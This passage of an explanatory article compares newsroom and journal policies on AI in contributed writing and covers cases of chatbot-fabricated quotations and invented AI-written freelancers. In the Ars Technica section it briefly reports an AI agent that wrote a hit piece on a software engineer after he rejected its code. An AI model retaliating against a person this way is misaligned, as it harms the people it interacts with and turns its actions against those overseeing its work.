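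Other employers have accepted AI clauses. Editor and Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails* reports a three-year deal. Journalists at Time magazine, who belong to the same New York local as the Times Guild, won what the NewsGuild of New York calls strong AI protections. These contracts weaken the claim that a multi-year agreement can't sensibly cover AI, although it is too early to know how well the clauses will work over time.

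### The protests and the state of the talks

Each side blames the other for the delay. At a rally outside the Times's headquarters in May, Luttrell accused the company of dismissing its employees' needs. A spokesperson told Fox News that management had waited 225 days for the Guild's response to its wage proposals. The two sides also disagreed about pay, health care, hybrid work and The Athletic, so a settlement on AI alone would not have produced a contract.

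On 17 September, Guild members protested over health care costs and AI outside the paper's 175th anniversary gala at Spring Studios in Manhattan. They handed fliers to arriving guests while a truck with a digital billboard showed their messages, Katz reported. Five days later, the union complained to senior executives that a police officer had warned its members they could be arrested if they entered a restricted area. It accused management of trying to "silence" them, according to *NYT Guild Says Staffers Were Warned They Could Be Arrested* (Katz, 2026).

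According to the union's account in *PICKET SIGN OF THE WEEK* (Phillips, 2026), health care costs and AI protections were still the sticking points on 26 September. There was no public report of a deal by early December, nine months after the old contract expired.

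## How other publications treat AI in contributed work

The A.V. Club, an American site about film, television and music, has one short AI policy for all staff members and contributors, while the Times has separate rules for staff and freelancers. The *AI Policy* forbids "AI authorship" of reviews, features, lists and essays. It allows spelling and grammar checkers, which it treats as administrative software, along with analytics dashboards.

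A contributor can therefore use a spelling checker. Grammar software that rewrites whole sentences is still a problem, because the policy also includes a promise to readers that "every published word" is human-generated. The policy doesn't cover research or advice, so a critic may presumably ask a chatbot about a director's earlier films.

Both publications' rules on drafting match those of most of the trade. Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) reports that most newsrooms with AI policies explicitly ban using generative AI to write or make images. Publications differ more on smaller uses of AI and on what writers have to tell their editors.

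### Ars Technica's rule on sources

The technology site Ars Technica tightened its policy after a failure much like the one in the Times's Carney article. On 13 February 2026 it published a story by Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, about an AI agent that wrote a hit piece on the software engineer Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code. Ars took the story down two days later because it contained fabricated quotations, and later fired Edwards, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

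Edwards, who had been working while ill, explained what happened in a statement that Tobitt quotes. He first tried to extract verbatim passages from Shambaugh's blog post with an experimental AI tool. The tool did not process the post, which described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with paraphrases in his notes and mistook them for Shambaugh's words. He could have caught the mistake quickly by searching the post for any of the phrases.

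Ars already had a written rule against publishing AI-generated material, except as a clearly labelled demonstration. Its updated guidelines add that reporters must not use AI to "generate, extract, or summarise" material that they then attribute to a named source. The new rule covers paraphrases and descriptions of a person's views as well as direct quotations. Reporters must get this material directly from interviews, transcripts, published statements or documents.

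The most useful word in the Ars rule is "extract." Edwards had only wanted to extract quotations, and the Times's bureau chief evidently believed she had an extract from a transcript, so a ban on AI-written quotations wouldn't have stopped either of them. The rule covers anything the tool returns, so a reporter doesn't have to judge whether the output is accurate to know that the rule applies.

The rule adds a few minutes of work for each quotation, which seems reasonable. A reporter with a 400-page deposition can't ask a chatbot for the best quotations and paste one into the story. The reporter could presumably ask it where the witness discusses money and then read those pages, because the quotation would then come from the document.

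### Rules that permit more

Undark, a science magazine, lets contributors use AI for brainstorming and as a research aid, much as they might use Google or Wikipedia. The reporting, sourcing and writing must still be the journalist's own. Undark's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* also bans AI-generated text in story pitches, while the known wording of the Times's policy is unclear on whether its ban covers them.

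Stanford Law Review allows much more and calls its position "permissive". Its *AI Policy* (2026) lets authors use generative AI but requires them to disclose at submission any use that has significantly affected the article's substance, originality or reliability. They don't have to disclose using it for minor copy editing, broad background research or help in finding sources. This is less risky for a law journal than for a newspaper, because a law journal's student editors normally check the footnotes one by one and would probably catch an invented court case.

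| Publication | Who is covered | AI editing | AI research | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, freelancer policy | Freelancers | No | High-level brainstorming; more only with approval, for stories about AI | No general duty known |
| Ars Technica | Everything it publishes | No AI-generated text except labelled demonstrations | Not for material attributed to a named source | To readers, for demonstrations |
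| The A.V. Club | Staff and contributors | Spelling and grammar checks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Undark | Staff and contributors | Light copy-editing | Yes | To readers, when AI is the subject |
| Stanford Law Review | Authors | Yes | Yes | To editors, when the use is significant |

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI Usage Policy*, updated in December 2025, commits the newspaper to telling readers when AI tools "meaningfully shape reporting or storytelling" and explaining how. The policy doesn't mention freelancers, but the paper could hardly keep this promise for a freelance article unless the writer had told an editor about using AI.

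### The Times's three cases under these rules

Ars Technica's rule would have most clearly forbidden the false Poilievre quotation, even if the reporter had paraphrased him instead. Undark's requirement that sourcing come directly from the journalist would also have ruled it out. The A.V. Club's policy makes writers responsible for accuracy, but it wouldn't have warned the reporter while she was using the tool. Stanford's rule might not have helped, because she had used AI to find a speech, and authors there don't have to disclose help in locating sources.

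Alex Preston asked an AI tool to lengthen his book review, and the tool wrote some of the sentences. Undark, The A.V. Club and Ars Technica all forbid that. Stanford's rule would have allowed it, but he would have had to disclose it if the effect was significant. He might have decided that 150 words of padding weren't significant. But if he had disclosed them, an editor could have asked which sentences were new, searched for them online, and might well have found the Guardian review.

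The rules differ most on Kate Gilgan's essay. She took advice from chatbots on structure and tone and may have accepted some rewording. The A.V. Club's ban on AI authorship doesn't clearly cover advice, though its promise about every published word would exclude a sentence that a chatbot had rephrased. Ars's rule on sources doesn't apply to this kind of memoir, and its older rule would apply only if a chatbot had produced some of the wording. Stanford would have allowed all of it but would probably have expected her to disclose it, since the chatbots influenced the order she told the story in.

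Two Australian publications responded differently to a similar case. Jo Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to the deputy prime minister, told the news site Crikey in March 2026 that she had used ChatGPT to proofread and "sense check" her work, to suggest subheadings and in some cases to find better phrasings. Crikey bans AI and took down four of her articles. The Saturday Paper, whose publisher also bans AI in producing journalism, left up an article of hers from February with a note about "limited use of ChatGPT for research and as a thesaurus".

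Two financial newspapers differed just as widely that August. The Financial Times found that the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann had used AI to shorten a draft of his column. It kept the column online and added a note at the top explaining that its code prohibits AI "in the writing process". Less than two weeks later, The Wall Street Journal defended an opinion article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who said "of course I used AI" and compared it to using a calculator. The Journal's opinion editor said nobody could doubt that the article was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. The editor was probably right, but this standard favours famous contributors, because a paper has no long relationship with an unknown freelancer to help it judge whether the opinion is genuine.

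### Freelancers who do not exist

None of these rules would have stopped Margaux Blanchard, who apparently did not exist. In August 2025, someone using that name pitched a story to Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine called Dispatch. It was about Gravemont, a fictitious former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained on human remains. Furedi thought the pitch sounded like ChatGPT but was otherwise perfect for him. He could find no trace of the town, so he asked to see the public records the writer claimed to have obtained. The writer replied but ignored his request.

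Furedi alerted Press Gazette, a British trade publication. In *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, Tobitt (2025) identified at least six publications that had carried Blanchard's work since April. Most of that work quoted people Tobitt could not trace. Each byline had made the next pitch more believable. One editor who had rejected Blanchard commented under the article that he might have believed the pitch if he had seen those bylines first.

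Wired had already caught Blanchard in May, after publishing a feature about couples who married inside games such as Minecraft. The discovery began when the writer couldn't supply the details Wired's payment system needed and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor ran the story through two AI detectors, and both classed it as probably human, but a closer look at the details showed that it was invented. According to Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, the magazine admitted that it had skipped the fact-check and senior edit that new contributors should generally get.

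According to the same report, an editor at another magazine turned Blanchard down and made up a source to illustrate what the pitch had lacked. Blanchard replied with a reporting plan that included interviewing this made-up source.

Business Insider removed two essays published under the name Margaux Blanchard within hours of Press Gazette's questions. After a wider review, it had removed 38 essays in all over doubts about who wrote them or whether they were true. It is still unclear who was behind the Blanchard name. A hoaxer known as Andrew Frelon claimed to have run the hoax as a test of automated pitching, but he tagged his confession "satire" and "fiction", as Tobitt reported in *AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux Blanchard* (2025).

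The Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news site, found its invented writer in much the same way as Wired. On 7 April 2026 it published an opinion column about the gig economy that had seemed unremarkable to Kevin Edwards, who edits the section. Then the author sent an invoice under a different name. Edwards checked the author's emails and found that every social-media link in the signature was dead or had never existed. An editor elsewhere had already identified the same writer as fake, and the author's photograph was also AI-generated. In *We Unknowingly Published an AI Column by a Fake Author*, Edwards wrote that other recent columns from new authors had also come from invented people, and that he had pulled three that were awaiting publication.

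In both cases, the payment aroused suspicion only after the article had been published. A writer willing to invent a town would also lie in a signed statement about AI. The Times requires contributors to submit their own reporting and writing. These articles plainly did not meet that standard, but such a rule only gives an editor grounds to remove them after someone notices.

Some people use AI to place articles for reasons other than money. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that users of accounts originating in Iran had used ChatGPT to help place almost 100 articles under seven false bylines, mostly in small and medium-sized outlets. One Florida newspaper did not check a column's author because the column came through a think tank that regularly sent the paper material.

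### Checking that the writer is real

Business Insider said it had strengthened its verification procedures but gave no details. At the other publication, Edwards announced staff training, a formal AI policy and tighter editing. He also planned to recruit more writers through local networks and to favour Mississippi subjects, because a stranger writing from abroad is easier to catch on those. He didn't think AI detectors were reliable enough to help much.

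The Ottawa Citizen adopted the strictest check after it ran three opinion pieces in 2025 by a "Daniel Robson", who later refused to meet, citing dental surgery and a trip to France. New opinion writers must now meet a staff journalist in person, pose for a photograph, and live in Ottawa or spend a lot of time there.

Few newspapers with national or foreign coverage could copy the Ottawa rule. A video call is the obvious substitute, and Science is among the publications turning to phone and Zoom calls. In September 2026 the magazine removed an article by someone who had impersonated the British science journalist Caroline Williams and communicated only by email. Its managing news editor said calls are "probably not a perfect system either".

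Documents can be faked too. An editor at City AM traced a supposedly American freelancer, "Joseph Wales", to Nairobi, where a man named Wilson Kaharua had been using AI to answer calls for pitches. Kaharua said he had used a fake driving licence and a PayPal account in the false name to get paid by some clients. His American phone number cost $3.99 a month. He agreed to a video interview, as did a man in Nigeria who had sent suspicious pitches to the Canadian magazine The Tyee. A video call can confirm that a person exists, but that person may not have done any reporting.

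Checking the reporting is more effective. An editor can call one of the people quoted, or ask for notes and recordings before accepting a first article. *Who's Sending AI Scam Story Pitches to Newsrooms?* (Krichel, 2026) reports that The Local, a Toronto magazine whose editor exposed another doubtful freelancer in 2025, now gets annotated drafts from all its freelancers. Such checks would also catch some honest writers' errors. But they take time, and Plagiarism Today's *Mississippi Publication Accidentally Publishes AI Article* (2026) points out that many newsrooms don't have it and that editors are rarely trained to vet authors.

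Much of the harm falls on honest newcomers. The editors of The Local and the National Observer told Krichel that they had stopped issuing open calls for pitches after their close calls and now rely on writers they know. The Local's editor called this "pretty tragic", because a good pitch used to get unknown writers a chance. He also treats a writer living in a different country from the story as a warning sign. That is sensible for a Toronto magazine, but at a paper like the Times it would count against many genuine foreign freelancers.

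Much of the information about these cases comes from Press Gazette, which now has an interest in the problem because it has its own screening product for publishers, Made by Humans (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*). But the publications themselves have confirmed the main cases, and Edwards gave his account in his own newspaper.

### A ban or a duty to disclose

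An editor can forbid real writers from using AI or require them to disclose it. Mills and Russo (2026) make a good case for a ban in *The American Conservative's AI Writing Policy*, which the political magazine published in October 2026. They argue that readers can trust journalism only if a person answers for all of it, and that a journalist can answer for all of an article only by writing all of it. This includes the dull background paragraphs, they say, because checking a minor fact sometimes changes the whole story. The magazine still allows AI as a research tool, and its editors run every submission through AI detectors.

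The point about background paragraphs is persuasive. The general argument is weaker, because a publication can also hold a writer responsible for text that software produced. The Times dropped Preston over sentences he hadn't written, and Ars Technica fired Benj Edwards over quotations from a chatbot.

Global Voices, an international site that publishes writing and translations by contributors, has a different reason for its ban. It acknowledges that chatbots are especially convenient for people writing in a second language. But it wants ideas that don't fit "the standard language or the standard ways of thinking", and it expects a language model to make them more like whatever is most common in its training data. This answers part of the complaint that bans are unfair to second-language writers, provided the editors accept unusual English. A newspaper that bans AI but prefers polished drafts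 can't give the same answer.

A ban is clear only to people who have read it, and Crikey's editor admitted that the site hadn't sent Tarnawsky its guidelines before she submitted the article. Broader bans also create odder edge cases. Richard Tofel, who writes a newsletter on journalism, asks in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing* (2026) whether it makes sense to stop a writer from using AI to condense his own work, as the Financial Times does, when Microsoft Word has long flagged people's sentence structures. The comparison is a little generous to AI, because Word leaves the writer to fix the sentence. But it's fair to ask whether Hausmann's readers lost anything.

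A ban on AI can fail unnoticed when a writer doesn't disclose using it. In May 2025, a freelancer for the syndication company King Features used an AI agent to make a summer reading list, despite the company's strict policy against AI-created content. The Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer both printed the list, which included books that don't exist. Under its current policy, the Inquirer expects outside news organisations to have compatible AI principles, but King Features' own policy didn't prevent the list from being printed.

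A duty to disclose fails in a similar way. Santiago Schnell, whose Washington Post column a detector had classed as AI-written, resigned as Dartmouth's provost in October 2026. According to a news digest from Bowdoin College (2026), a committee found that he had not disclosed AI use in a paper and a newspaper op-ed, although both publishers required disclosure. He said he had used AI only as an editing aid. Gilgan also thought of her chatbots as something like an editor. A rule that covers only "significant" use will miss people like these, who sincerely believe their use was minor.

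Disclosure rules still have the practical advantage that writers who follow them show editors what to check. A writer who breaks a ban has every reason to hide the passages that most need checking. The choice between disclosure and a ban therefore depends on whether more writers would report AI use honestly than would stop using AI if told to. None of these cases settles that question, since each became public because something went wrong.

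Mills and Russo cite Pew Research Center surveys as support for their ban. In these surveys, 94% of Americans considered it important to know whether AI had generated what they were seeing, and only 10% expected AI to be good for journalism. The 10% figure fits their argument, but the 94% figure is at least as good an argument for labeling AI-generated work as for banning it.

Vague labels can backfire. Cynthia Tu, a data reporter at Sahan Journal in Minnesota, told Columbia Journalism Review that readers had mostly responded well when the site explained how and why it used AI, and more negatively when it merely mentioned AI. This is one newsroom's impression of the people who wrote in, and its readers already knew and liked the site. Still, it suggests that the Financial Times's note, which told readers that AI had condensed a longer draft, is a better model than "produced with the help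 of AI".

Anika Collier Navaroli, who writes an advice column for the same magazine, gives an example of complete disclosure in Columbia Journalism Review's *How Transparent Should I Be About AI?* (2026). She reports that she asked ChatGPT for synonyms, that autocomplete reminded her how to spell "chagrin", and that Google's AI Overview confirmed something she had misremembered. She cut that claim when Gemini couldn't find a source for it. Few readers would finish a list like that under a book review, but an editor would find it useful, particularly the part about the false memory, and could reduce it to one specific sentence for publication. The Times would have to permit some of these uses before it could ask freelancers for such a list, because under the present policy anyone who submitted one might be admitting to a violation.
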